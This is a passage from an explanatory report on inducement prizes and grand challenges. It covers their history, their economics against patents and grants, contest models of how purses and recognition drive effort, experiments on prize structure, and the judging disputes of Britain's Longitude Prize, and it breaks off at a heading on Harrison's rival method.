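# Inducement prizes and grand challenges: how far recognition drives entrants, and whether prizes could turn AI labs toward safety

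## What inducement prizes are and what entrants can win

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance and pays only to whoever reaches a stated goal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Effective Methods across Federal Agencies* gives the example of Raymond Orteig, a hotelier who in 1919 offered $25,000 to the first person to fly nonstop between New York and Paris. The offer lapsed in 1924 without a winner, and Orteig renewed it for five years. Nine teams had formally entered by 1926, and Charles Lindbergh, then a little-known aviator, won in 1927. Orteig set the goal and the purse, which is the cash a prize pays, left the choice of pilot, aircraft and route to the entrants, and paid only the winner.

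Entrants in such contests often spend more between them than the purse, sometimes ten times as much, so the cash alone does not easily explain why they enter. Part of the explanation is recognition, meaning everything that a win or a good showing brings through other people's opinion. How large a part it plays matters for prize design, because a sponsor who thinks entrants come for the money will raise the purse, while one who thinks they come for recognition will spend on publicity and respected judges. It also bears on whether prizes could draw frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), into competing on safety, since few purses would look large to companies of that size.

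### Kinds of prize and contest

A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done. Researchers may work harder because the Nobel exists, but it cannot steer them towards a particular problem because nobody has named one. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) ties the choice between inducement and recognition prizes to where the idea starts. If a need is well known, a sponsor can offer a prize for meeting it and set a performance standard. If only one person has had the valuable idea, no sponsor could have written the standard beforehand, and judges can only reward the idea once they see it. Maurer and Scotchmer concede that the line is fuzzy, because a sponsor can state a need very precisely or hardly at all.

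The term "grand challenge" can refer to either an inducement prize or a grant programme, built around a hard goal that outsiders can easily understand. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the name for an inducement prize, a public contest for robotic off-road vehicles with a $1 million purse. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges, which began in 2003, are grant programmes that issue public calls and mainly fund research proposals up front.

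Inducement prizes also differ in how they end. In a first-to-goal contest, the first entrant to reach a fixed standard wins. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems work this way and have no closing date. Orteig's contest was similar but had a closing date, which he proved willing to move. In a best-by-deadline contest, the best entrant on a set date wins. Google ran one in 2002, inviting programmers to do "something interesting" with a library of web pages. The winner combined the pages with census addresses so that users could search by place. Such a loose goal would not work in a first-to-goal contest, where entrants need to know exactly when they have finished.

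*10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a literature review by Challenge Works, a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, associates first-to-goal contests with speed and best-by-deadline contests with quality and novelty. Every contest needs an adjudicator to decide whether someone has met the goal and who gets the credit. Judging is harder in best-by-deadline contests, because comparing several unlike entries takes more judgement than checking one entry against a standard. The deadline can also arrive before anyone has produced something worthwhile.

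### Decline and revival

The rulers of Spain, the Netherlands and Britain all offered rewards for ways to find longitude at sea, the earliest in 1567, and Britain's Longitude Prize of 1714 is still the standard example. Learned societies then began offering prizes routinely. The Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, published yearly lists of inventions it wanted and offered medals and cash for them. The Society for the Encouragement of National Industry did the same in Paris from 1801. Both societies had limited success. By 1820 the Paris society had paid out only about 42% of the 184,000 francs it had offered, and some of its prizes drew no entries. The London society at first refused to let winners take out patents, so inventors with something valuable tended to go elsewhere, and by 1851 it was itself campaigning for stronger patent laws. Challenge Works dates the wider decline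 of prizes to the early twentieth century and attributes it to the patent system and the rise of research grants. Prizes began to revive in the 1990s. The XPRIZE Foundation announced a $10 million prize for private spaceflight in 1996, a National Academy of Engineering workshop recommended attention to prizes as a policy tool in 1999, and a few US agencies ran trials over the next decade. In 2010 Congress authorized every federal agency to run prize competitions through the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act.

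In 2009, the consultancy McKinsey measured the first part of this revival using 219 prizes worth at least $100,000 each. Inducement prizes accounted for 3% of the prize money before 1991 and 78% by 2007. Newer official figures cover only the US government. Kempe (2024), in *Celebrating Record Years in Prize Competitions and Citizen Science*, reports 251 federal competitions with purses totaling $194.4 million in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, a record for a two-year reporting period. The median competition drew 33 submissions. The total is incomplete because agencies acting under other laws don't have to report.

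It is unclear whether the number of contests is still growing. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than 2,000 federal competitions over fiscal years 2010 to 2022, or about 150 a year. *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts 607 for 2020 to 2025, or about 100 a year. The two counts may use different rules, which could explain the drop. Either way, prizes remain a small part of public research funding. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, who chaired the workshop behind the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), described them as still relatively rare compared with grants and contracts.

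### Prizes, patents and grants

All three devices address the same problem, which is that rivals can copy an invention cheaply because it consists largely of information. An inventor who expects to pay for research and then compete with firms that did not may decide not to start. The table shows the role of each device.

| | Inducement prize | Patent | Grant or research contract |
|---|---|---|---|
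| Who bears the loss if the research fails | The entrants | The inventor and any investors | Mostly the funder |
| Who chooses the method | The entrants | The inventor | The researcher, with the funder's approval |
| What the funder must know in advance | What it wants and roughly what that is worth | Very little | Which people and projects deserve support |
| Who pays | The sponsor, on success | Buyers, through a higher price | The funder, usually as costs arise |

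The economic case for prizes over patents is that prizes can reward inventors without monopoly pricing. In Maurer and Scotchmer's notation, an invention would bring users a benefit *v* each year if competing firms sold it. A patent holder captures a fraction π of that benefit as profit over a patent life of *T* (discounted, so that later years count for less), so the patent is worth π*vT* to the inventor. The monopoly price also shuts out some people who would have bought at the competitive price, which destroys a share *d* of the yearly benefit and loses society *dvT* in total. If a sponsor instead pays a prize of exactly π*vT* and puts the invention in the public domain, the inventor has the same incentive and society avoids that loss. The taxes that fund the prize also do harm, but economists usually think a broad tax does less harm than a monopoly price in a single market.

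The argument holds only if the sponsor can establish *v*, and the sponsor must also allow for failure. Drug companies estimate that fewer than one in five of their development efforts produces a drug. A sponsor who rewards only successes must then pay at least five times the average cost of an effort, or firms will lose money by trying. Governments like prizes because they pay only for results, but this moves the risk of failure to entrants, and those who care about money will want compensation for it.

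Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, worked out when each device does best. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit him with the first formal treatment of how the choice should depend on who knows what. On Challenge Works' summary, he found that any of the three can win:

- A prize beats a patent when the sponsor has good information about both the social value of the invention and the cost of the research.
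- A patent is better when the sponsor lacks that information, because the inventor can judge the market and buyers will settle the reward.
- Either of them beats a contract when research costs are uncertain.
- A contract suits incremental work that will probably succeed.

In Wright's model, prizes work especially well for problems that are hard but not long shots, and where research capacity is scarce. Scarcity matters because a large purse can otherwise attract many teams that repeat one another's work and keep their findings secret, until their combined spending exceeds the value of the result. Gallini and Scotchmer explain that when only one firm can do the research, a purse equal to the result's social value gives that firm the same aims as society. When more firms can do it, the same purse may draw too much effort.

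Gallini and Scotchmer argue that researchers have a reason to use grants well, even though they could take the money and do little, because their reputation with the funder affects their chances of getting another grant. The US National Institutes of Health do not withhold money when a project disappoints, but a researcher who wastes one grant will struggle to get the next. A grant thus works somewhat like a prize for the researcher's previous results.

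Wright doubted that sponsors often know enough to set a good prize. Challenge Works replies that modern organisers consult experts and users at length before fixing the prize amount, though it has run more than 100 prizes and so has an interest in that answer. The economic historian Zorina Khan took the opposite view at the National Academies workshop, arguing that panels rather than buyers decide what a prize is worth and that no process corrects them when they are wrong. She would reserve prizes for work that markets do not drive. Maurer and Scotchmer instead criticise models like Wright's for treating the ways of producing knowledge as common knowledge, which leaves out the case where good ideas are scarce.

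Sponsors have since eased the choice between a prize and a patent by letting winners keep their patents. Challenge Works describe a model by Alberto Galasso and colleagues that supports this practice. In the model, the prize money rewards what the rules can measure, such as range or accuracy, and the patent gives the winner a reason to care about other qualities, such as whether the invention can be manufactured. An entrant may therefore be working towards a reward the sponsor does not provide. John Hyatt developed celluloid in the nineteenth century while pursuing a billiard-table maker's prize for an ivory substitute. According to Maurer and Scotchmer, he then saw how many other uses the material had and chose the patent over the prize.

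### Purse, signal value and esteem

Hyatt's patent income came from the product itself, and he could have earned it even if no one had offered a prize. The contest adds three possible rewards for an entrant, which are the purse, signal value and esteem. Signal value is the part of recognition that the entrant can later turn into money through contracts, customers, investors or recruits. Esteem is admiration for the achievement, valued for its own sake. Recognition is signal value and esteem together.

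CureVac, a German biotechnology company, is an example of a prize's signal value. It won the European Commission's first inducement prize, for a new way to produce and transport vaccines. Barbara Kowatsch, a former Commission official, told the National Academies workshop that the prize helped the company win substantial further funding from a foundation. A funder that cannot easily judge a young company's technology may take an expert jury's verdict as evidence. Entrants can value esteem even when it brings no later funding or work. A retired engineer with nothing to sell and no wish for a job may still want very much to be the person who solved the problem.

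Teams spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE, the 1996 spaceflight contest. That is a leverage of more than ten, where leverage is the total spent by all entrants divided by the purse. Challenge Works leans towards explaining such spending by signal value, meaning that teams want a seal of quality that brings later work and investment. This is plausible, but leverage cannot establish it. Teams may overrate their chances, or they may be building something they mean to sell anyway. If they would have built it anyway, the prize has little additionality, which is the part of a result that would not have happened without the prize.

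Contests without a cash prize don't show how far recognition drives entrants either. CSET examined 44 federal competitions on health data and AI, and several of them paid nothing, including all six that the Food and Drug Administration ran. One of those six, in 2020, asked for better software to find genetic variants in stretches of DNA that are difficult to map. People entered, so something other than cash drew them. But a high score could help a company sell its software or a young scientist find a post, as well as please them for its own sake. Being named on a published paper, one of the non-cash rewards CSET lists, is likewise both an honour and something to put on a CV.

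It is hard to tell whether entrants want signal value or esteem, because publicity raises both. If a sponsor advertises a contest more widely and more teams enter, the new teams may want customers or admirers, and the entry figures look the same in both cases. Asking teams helps only partly, since a founder has reasons to talk about the mission rather than the next funding round. Some entrants also care about the problem itself, whoever gets the credit. Roy Rosin of Penn Medicine, a US hospital system, told the workshop that staff in its internal contests were motivated more by passion for the issue, and by time and resources to work on it, than by prize money.

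Better evidence would come from cases that separate signal value from esteem, such as entrants with nothing to sell or winners whose success is known only to buyers. Such cases are uncommon, and most studies of prizes can at best separate cash from recognition as a whole. The distinction still matters for the rest of this report because signal value and esteem fail to motivate entrants in different situations. A seal of quality is most useful to an entrant whom investors and customers don't yet know, and it may add little for a company that already has their attention. Esteem could still motivate the people inside that company, provided they respect the judges and their peers are watching.

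## How a contest turns money and recognition into effort

A sponsor choosing between a larger purse and more publicity needs to know how much effort each would bring. Economists usually start from the Tullock contest, a model that Gordon Tullock developed to study rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a privilege rather than to produce something. In this model, the winner's gain is the purse plus the value of the recognition, so a sponsor can calculate how much extra effort a given amount of recognition should bring. The model also implies that a sponsor can learn little about entrants' motives from how much they spend.

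### Effort in the standard contest

Suppose *n* equally able entrants compete for a win worth *V* to each, where *V* is the purse plus the money value of the recognition a win brings. Each entrant chooses how much to spend and cannot get the money back. In the simplest version, an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that other economists have derived formulas of this type from models of innovation tournaments and patent races, so the case for using them here does not rest only on research into rent-seeking.

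If one entrant spends *x* and all entrants together spend *X*, that entrant's expected winnings are (*x*/*X*)*V*, where *V* is the value of winning. The entrant chooses *x* to maximize its expected winnings minus its spending, (*x*/*X*)*V* − *x*.

1. One more dollar raises the entrant's chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², which shrinks as rivals spend more heavily.
2. The entrant keeps adding money until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1.
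3. Corchón proves that there is only one equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which nobody would gain by changing their own spending alone, and that equal entrants all spend the same amount in it. The total *X* is then *nx*.
4. Substituting *nx* for *X* gives *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each entrant therefore spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

Suppose four entrants compete for a $2 million purse, and winning also brings recognition worth $3 million. *V* is then $5 million, so each entrant spends 3 × 5/16, or about $0.94 million, for a total of $3.75 million. With the purse alone, each would spend $0.375 million, for a total of $1.5 million. Recognition therefore adds $2.25 million of effort at no extra prize money and raises leverage from 0.75 to almost 1.9.

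Corchón also solves a more general version, in which a number between 0 and 1 measures how strongly spending affects the result. The simple formula sets it at 1. Equilibrium spending is proportional to this number, so at 0.5 the four entrants would spend half as much, and at 0 the result would be random and nobody would have a reason to spend anything. Erratic judging can therefore reduce effort even if the prize money and publicity stay the same.

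The formula also assumes that recognition is worth the same to everyone. Recognition brings less effort when only some of the serious entrants want it. Suppose that just two teams compete for the $2 million purse. They spend $1 million in total if neither cares about recognition, and $2.5 million if it is worth $3 million to both. If it is worth $3 million to only one of them, the total is about $1.43 million, because that team faces a rival with less reason to spend and can spend less itself.

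### What spending above the purse implies

Entrants who judge their chances and costs correctly will not spend more in total than a win is worth. Their chances of winning add up to at most one, so their expected winnings add up to at most *V*, and none would knowingly spend more than it expected to gain. This limit doesn't depend on Tullock's formula. If such entrants together spend ten times the purse, as the Ansari XPRIZE teams did, either a win is worth at least ten times the purse to some of them, or part of the spending pays for something they can sell whether they win or not.

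Entrants may also underestimate their costs. If the four teams competed for the same $2 million purse but a win brought no recognition, and each team expected to pay only 40 cents for every dollar it ended up paying, each would spend $0.375 million divided by 0.4, or about $0.94 million. Each team spent the same amount when recognition was worth $3 million and it knew its costs. Because both accounts produce the same figures, the model can't be used to tell which is right. It also can't be used to divide recognition into signal value and esteem, because they enter *V* as a single sum.

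Different kinds of misjudgement have different effects, though. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study teams that know their costs but think their own effort counts for λ times as much as it really does. Spending rises with λ until λ reaches *n* − 1, then falls, because a team that thinks it has nearly won sees little to gain from spending another dollar. In the simple contest above, their model gives total spending of *n*(*n* − 1)λ*V*/(*n* − 1 + λ)², which is at most *nV*/4. Four teams competing for the purse alone could spend at most $2 million between them, so $3.75 million would need another explanation. With ten teams that each think their effort counts double, the total is almost 1.5 times *V*. Reaching ten times the purse this way would take at least 40 teams, and they would have to be wildly overconfident unless there were many more of them.

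Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prefer their version because they read the evidence as showing that entrepreneurs and managers usually understand the stakes and the costs and misjudge only their prospects. That seems less certain for a team trying to build something nobody has built before, since it doesn't yet know the cost.

People overspend in laboratory contests even when no customer or investor is watching. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed the experiments and found that in the median study, subjects spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. In the simple model, overspending on that scale could raise total spending somewhat above the purse, but to no more than about 1.7 times it, so it would not explain the largest ratios of spending to purse that sponsors report. Laboratory stakes are small, however, and the figure may not carry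 over to engineering teams.

In a separate chapter on rent-seeking, Sheremeta lists enjoyment of winning among the likely causes, along with a wish to do better than others, limited reasoning and biased judgement. Some experimenters measure enjoyment of winning by inviting bids for a prize of zero. People who bid want something other than money, but not necessarily esteem, because they may enjoy winning even if nobody else finds out.

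### Status as the prize

The Tullock formula treats recognition as a fixed amount, like prize money. In practice, part of it depends on how many people the winner has beaten. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) models this. Contestants differ in ability, and each knows only their own. A designer sorts them into categories by performance, and each contestant's status equals the number of people in lower categories minus the number in higher ones. Status sums to zero across all contestants, because anyone who moves up lowers someone else's status.

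The designer cannot increase total status but can choose the number and size of the categories to maximize effort. The table applies Moldovanu and colleagues' formula to four contestants whose abilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The effort figures have no unit outside the model, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Categories | Status, from first place to last | Total effort |
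|---|---|---|
| One winner, three others | +3, −1, −1, −1 | 2.4 |
| Two at the top, two below | +2, +2, −2, −2 | 3.2 |
| A winner, a runner-up, two others | +3, +1, −2, −2 | 3.6 |
| A full ranking | +3, +1, −1, −3 | 4.0 |

Moldovanu and colleagues prove that the top category in the best arrangement contains only one person, whatever the spread of ability. The second and third rows show why. Splitting the top pair leaves the status of the bottom two unchanged. Whoever comes second now gains less, so contestants who expect to finish second try less hard. But the most able contestants have more to win, and their extra effort more than makes up for the loss.

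How finely a contest should rank everyone below the winner depends on how common talent is. A full ranking is best when able people are fairly common, as in the table. When outstanding ability is rare, it is best to name one winner and group everyone else together, because the many middling contestants then have a reasonable chance at a large reward. By this reasoning, a sponsor who expects a strong field would do better to publish a full leaderboard than to announce only the winner.

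The model fits a firm or an army better than an open contest because its basic version does not let contestants stay out. In a full ranking of four, whoever comes last has a status of −3 and would have been better off not entering. Moldovanu and colleagues also solve a version in which contestants may leave and status comes entirely from differences in prize money. In that version, the designer should pay one winner most of the budget and give everyone else a small equal sum, just enough to make up for having someone above them. If the budget is too small for that, it is better to admit fewer contestants.

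They do not take a position on whether people care about rank for its own sake or for what it brings later, so the results should hold for both esteem and signal value. A more serious objection is that status competition can use up much effort and leave people no better off on average. The paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) raises this concern about rich societies in general but adds that some competitions are worse than others. A contest that produces a useful invention is presumably one of the better ones.

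### When losers gain recognition too

In a real contest, one entrant can gain recognition without another losing any. A team that finishes third in front of a large audience may attract investors who had never heard of it, and the winner loses nothing. The effect of the losers' recognition on effort depends on how they earn it.

Suppose first that every loser gains the same amount, *L*, for taking part. Each entrant is then sure of at least *L* and competes only for the difference, *V* − *L*. If *L* is $1 million in the earlier example, total spending falls from $3.75 million to $3 million. Each entrant's expected profit rises from about $0.3 million to $1.25 million, which may attract new teams. It would take a total of 16 entrants to bring spending back to $3.75 million.

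Now suppose instead that losers gain recognition according to how well they perform, for example because the sponsor publishes every score. If each dollar of effort brings a team 20 cents' worth of recognition whether or not it wins, that dollar effectively costs 80 cents, and total spending rises by a quarter to about $4.7 million. Corchón treats a case with the same arithmetic, in which a win is worth more when the whole field is better. Recognition for performance therefore gets more work out of teams that have entered, while recognition for taking part mainly attracts entrants.

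Sponsors cannot hand out recognition without limit either. In *Status Incentives*, Besley argues that the status an honour conveys depends on its scarcity and on a clear rule that rewards only the deserving. A finalist's badge is worth less if half the field has one. In *Contests with network-based externalities*, Boosey and Brown tested a related case in the laboratory, in which losers connected to the winner also gained or lost money. Subjects responded to these gains and losses in the directions theory predicts, but again spent more than predicted. Boosey and Brown think the extra spending may reflect differences in how much people enjoy winning.

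### How many entrants to admit

With *V* fixed at $5 million, each entrant spends $1.25 million in a field of two, about $0.94 million in a field of four and $0.45 million in a field of ten. Total spending rises from $2.5 million with two entrants to $4.5 million with ten, but a sponsor usually wants one excellent solution rather than a large total. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) concluded from a model of research tournaments that sponsors should restrict entry, because each researcher works less as the field grows.

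Status could soften this effect, because the winner of a larger field beats more people. If recognition is worth $1 million for every rival beaten, *V* is still $5 million with four teams but rises to $9 million with eight. Each of the eight would spend about $0.98 million, slightly more than each of the four. Moldovanu and colleagues find something similar in their model, where total effort rises with the number of contestants as long as the designer puts newcomers in the lowest category. If the designer enlarges the top category instead, total effort can fall.

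Another argument for open entry is that more entrants try more approaches. In the model from *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008), a larger field weakens each entrant's effort but raises the chance that somebody finds an exceptional answer. Which effect matters more should depend on the problem.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested this with records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. TopCoder split the several hundred programmers in each event into virtual rooms of up to 20 and gave everyone the same three problems and 75 minutes. People competed mainly within their own room, because their rank there decided who received public credit and any cash. Nearly all rooms held between 15 and 20 people, partly because some people registered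 but didn't turn up, without knowing the problems or who their rivals would be. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for differences in skill. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting each problem in each room as a separate contest.

Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, against an overall average of 283. Across all problems, the best score hardly changed as rivals were added, but the effect differed between two kinds of problem. About half the problems drew on a single field and had a standard method. One of these, about stacking playing cards out over the edge of a table, received 264 submissions, 82% of them correct. Other problems mixed several fields, so it was unclear how to begin. Of the 338 programmers who opened one about passing and shooting in three-a-side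 basketball, only 47 produced a working solution.

On single-field problems, adding a rival lowered the best score in the room by about 5.5 points. On mixed problems, it raised the best score by about 2.2 points, though the average fell by about 2.3. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that sponsors should encourage open entry only for highly uncertain problems. The gain is small, and the programmers gave up little more than an hour. A crowd of rivals might more easily deter a team deciding whether to commit years of engineering.

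The same data have some bearing on recognition. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests paid cash. In the rest, each added rival lowered the average score by a similar amount, about 5.7 points. Programmers evidently put in enough effort without cash that added rivals could reduce it. TopCoder's executives also said they saw little difference in performance when contests paid cash, but this was their impression, not a controlled comparison. Members took their public ratings personally, and companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get one, so the ratings offered both esteem and a way to signal skill to employers.

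The strongest entrants may respond to added competition differently from the rest. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, followed 2,775 contestants through 755 software contests with random assignment. Most did worse against more competitors, but the most skilled did better. For a sponsor who needs only one winning solution, the response of the most skilled entrants matters more than the average response.

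Open entry also affects who competes. In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model, overconfidence always increases the number of entrants, and overconfident entrants can keep out others who judge their chances correctly. If the overconfident are also less able than they think, they put in less effort than the rest. A qualifying round might help by removing weak teams before they discourage better ones.

### Duplicated effort

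More entrants also mean more spending on solutions that nobody will use. Suppose that entering the contest costs a team $50,000. Each entrant's expected profit before that cost is *V*/*n*². If *V* is $5 million, new teams keep joining until there are ten, when the expected profit equals the entry cost. The ten teams spend $4.5 million on competing and $0.5 million on entering. The total is $5 million, the entire value of the win, so the entrants as a group gain nothing. In this model, a different entry cost would change the number of teams but not the total.

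Economists call this a common-pool problem, as when too many boats fish the same water. Each team considers its own chance of winning but ignores how its entry lowers everyone else's. Wright's warning about teams repeating one another's work rests on this reasoning. Challenge Works, summarising him, add that the wasted money and talent could have gone to other pressing problems, and that coordinated teams would reach the answer more cheaply.

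This cost is easier to overlook when recognition attracts most of the effort. A sponsor who doubles the purse has to find the money and will ask whether the result is worth it. Publicity may cost the sponsor little, but it takes engineers away from other projects just as a larger purse does. In the first example, recognition drew an extra $2.25 million of real resources into the contest, none of which would appear in the sponsor's accounts.

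However, when nobody knows which method will succeed, having ten teams try ten different methods may be a sensible way to search. If the losing teams publish their attempts, others can at least learn what doesn't work. TopCoder's mixed problems are a small example of extra attempts improving the best result. The case for limiting entry is strongest when the method is already known and teams mostly just have to carry it out.

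### One prize or several

A sponsor with a fixed purse can give it all to the winner or divide it. Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela showed in 2001 that a single first prize brings the most total effort when each additional unit of effort is equally burdensome and contestants care only about money. Moldovanu and colleagues explain in a later paper that prizes affect the ablest contestants most, so moving money from first place to lower places reduces effort at the top more than it raises effort in the middle. Several prizes can bring more effort when contestants dislike risk and differ widely in ability.

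The best way to divide the prize money also depends on luck. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) finds that a single prize brings the most effort when extreme luck is rare. When it is common, as in the sale of creative products, splitting the money into several prizes works better, because an entrant can do little to catch an extremely lucky rival but may still improve its place among the others with extra effort.

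In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) compared the two arrangements in a real contest they ran with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a biotechnology company. Technology workers and students had 54 hours to develop software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to high-quality medical equipment. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 entered alone and 91 in 39 teams. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups, each with $15,000 in prize money. In one group, the best entry won the full amount. In the other, the top ten entries shared the money, with $6,000 for first place, $3,000 for second and $600 for each place from fifth to tenth.

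About a third of entrants submitted something in each group (33% with one prize and 30% with ten), so offering only one prize did not drive people away. Teams seemed more willing to submit under the single prize, though this was uncertain. Six industry experts scored the entries. Those competing for a single prize ranked almost 25% higher on novelty, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the number of prizes had no effect. They also ranked somewhat higher overall, but that difference could easily be chance, and they did no better on the other four criteria. These quality results come from only 42 submissions. Graff Zivin and Lyons had expected any effect to appear in novelty, which makes that finding more credible than if they had picked it out afterwards.

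Most participants in both groups said they would have preferred several prizes, and even the winner of the single prize agreed. A sponsor who followed entrants' preferences would therefore have chosen the scheme that produced less novel work.

Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, found the reverse for a more routine task. Their subjects solved the most mazes when there were several prizes of different sizes, fewer with one large prize, and fewest when pay did not depend on performance. The advantage of several prizes was greatest when people knew how everyone had done in a practice round. Weaker contestants could then see that first place was out of reach, but the smaller prizes gave them a reason to keep trying. The two experiments suggest using one prize to encourage people to try something unusual, and several to keep all contestants working at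 a task they already know how to do.

Recognition makes it easier to choose between concentrating the cash and spreading it, because money is easier to divide than fame. At TopCoder, according to Boudreau and colleagues, coming first did far more for a programmer's reputation than any other position. If this holds generally, a sponsor could spread the cash so that more teams can afford to continue, and the winner would still get a large boost in reputation that nobody else receives. Neither experiment tested this combination, since both varied how the money was divided but not recognition separately.

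## Setting a target and judging who has met it: the Longitude Prize

Deciding who has won a prize can be hard even when the target is a number, as Britain's Longitude Prize shows. Parliament wrote the target into law in 1714. John Harrison's watch met it on a voyage to Barbados in 1764, but Harrison and his judges then argued for nine years about whether he had won.

People in the eighteenth century hardly ever used the phrase "Longitude Prize", according to research by the historian Rebekah Higgitt that Schaffer (2014) reports in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*. They spoke of rewards, which often compensated claimants for their costs.

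### The 1714 Act

Sailors in 1714 could find their latitude (position north or south) but had no accurate way to find their longitude (position east or west). Most estimated it from their speed and heading. Royal Museums Greenwich (2014) estimates that one in five ships sailing between Portugal and India was lost between 1550 and 1650, though shipwrecks had many causes. *The Board of Longitude* (2025) traces the British longitude rewards to two promoters who lobbied Parliament in their own interest. Parliament opened the rewards to anyone.

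The Longitude Prize offered £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree, or 60 geographical miles. According to the extract in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3*, the reward rose to £15,000 for a method accurate to within two thirds of that distance and £20,000 for one accurate to within half of it. The top reward was 200 times the Astronomer Royal's yearly salary.

Two requirements of the Act later came into conflict. The method had to be "Practicable and Useful at Sea", and a ship using it had to sail from Britain to the West Indies with an error in longitude no greater than the stated limit. Parliament did not say whether success on one voyage would prove that a method was practicable.

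The Act also did little to set up an adjudicator. It named 24 commissioners but gave them no resources as a body, and Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* contain no record of a confirmed meeting before 1737. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* that a standing Board formed only between the early 1760s and 1773, largely in response to the trials of Harrison's watch and two competing schemes. The commissioners were therefore still working out their procedures while they decided their most important case.

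### From miles to seconds

A clock can find longitude because the Earth turns at a steady rate. Harrison, in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, set out the reasoning for the public in 1767:

1. The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship sails west.
2. The navigator finds the local time by observing the sun and reads the time at the home port from a clock set before departure.
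3. Every four minutes of difference between the two times means one degree of longitude.
4. An error of half a degree therefore corresponds to a clock error of two minutes. A voyage to the West Indies took about six weeks, or 42 days, so the clock could drift by 120/42, or about 2.9 seconds a day.

| Reward | Greatest error in position | Greatest clock error on arrival | Average drift over six weeks |
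|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 miles (1 degree) | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds a day |
| £15,000 | 40 miles (2/3 degree) | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds a day |
| £20,000 | 30 miles (1/2 degree) | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds a day |

According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, Harrison aimed for an error of no more than three seconds a day, far better than the best watches of the time could manage. The total error allowed did not grow with the length of the voyage, so delays made the test harder. On the 1761 voyage to Jamaica, about 81 days passed between setting the watch and checking it on arrival. HPDST's *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica* gives the permitted error as 1 minute 54 seconds, or about 1.4 seconds a day.

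A clock does not have to run at exactly the right speed, however. If it gains ten seconds every day, a navigator who knows this can subtract the gain. Only unpredictable changes in the daily rate cause errors. Somebody had to decide what a clock's daily rate was, and this became a major source of dispute.

### Harrison's clocks at sea

Harrison was a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker. He took his first sea clock, H1, to Lisbon in 1736, and on the way home he correctly told the ship's officers that they were 60 miles off course. The next year the commissioners agreed to give him £500 for an improved clock, half of it up front. He found a basic flaw in that clock, H2, and spent 19 years on a third. By 1760 the commissioners had granted him £4,000 in all.

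The popular account doesn't make clear why Harrison would wait 24 years to compete if he had a working clock. History Today's *Longitude* cites newly found documents suggesting that H1 reached Lisbon with a very large error. If so, Harrison was probably right to wait, and the grants kept him working through a long period when he could not have won anything.

Harrison's fourth timekeeper, H4, looked like a large pocket watch. His son William took it to Jamaica, and the Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude* puts its error at five seconds after allowing for its daily rate of gain or loss. The commissioners still decided the test was insufficient. Three people had calculated the result for them, and Harrison complained that he could not appoint anyone to check the figures and could not see them himself for three years. When he saw them, he thought two of the calculations proved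 nothing and the third favoured him.

The judges had difficulty because nobody knew Jamaica's exact longitude. Ocean Navigator compared a chart and several seamen's manuals of the period with the modern position of Port Royal and found errors equivalent to 32 to 60 seconds of clock time. Such an error in the reference position would use up between a quarter and a half of the allowance before any error in the watch was counted.

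For the second trial, the commissioners sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to fix its longitude from the moons of Jupiter. These pass into the planet's shadow at the same moment for every observer, so astronomers in two places can compare their local times. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives H4's error on arrival as 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, or 9.6 miles. HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* puts the error in Maskelyne's observations at 8.77 miles, almost as much. Even if his error had hidden part of the watch's, the watch would have been wrong by only about 18 miles, within the 30-mile limit for the £20,000 prize.

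Before this voyage, Harrison had asked the commissioners to add a sentence to the instructions promising him the reward if the watch succeeded. He says that Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, told William the sentence would be mere tautology, since nobody could deny Harrison the money after a success.

### The rival method

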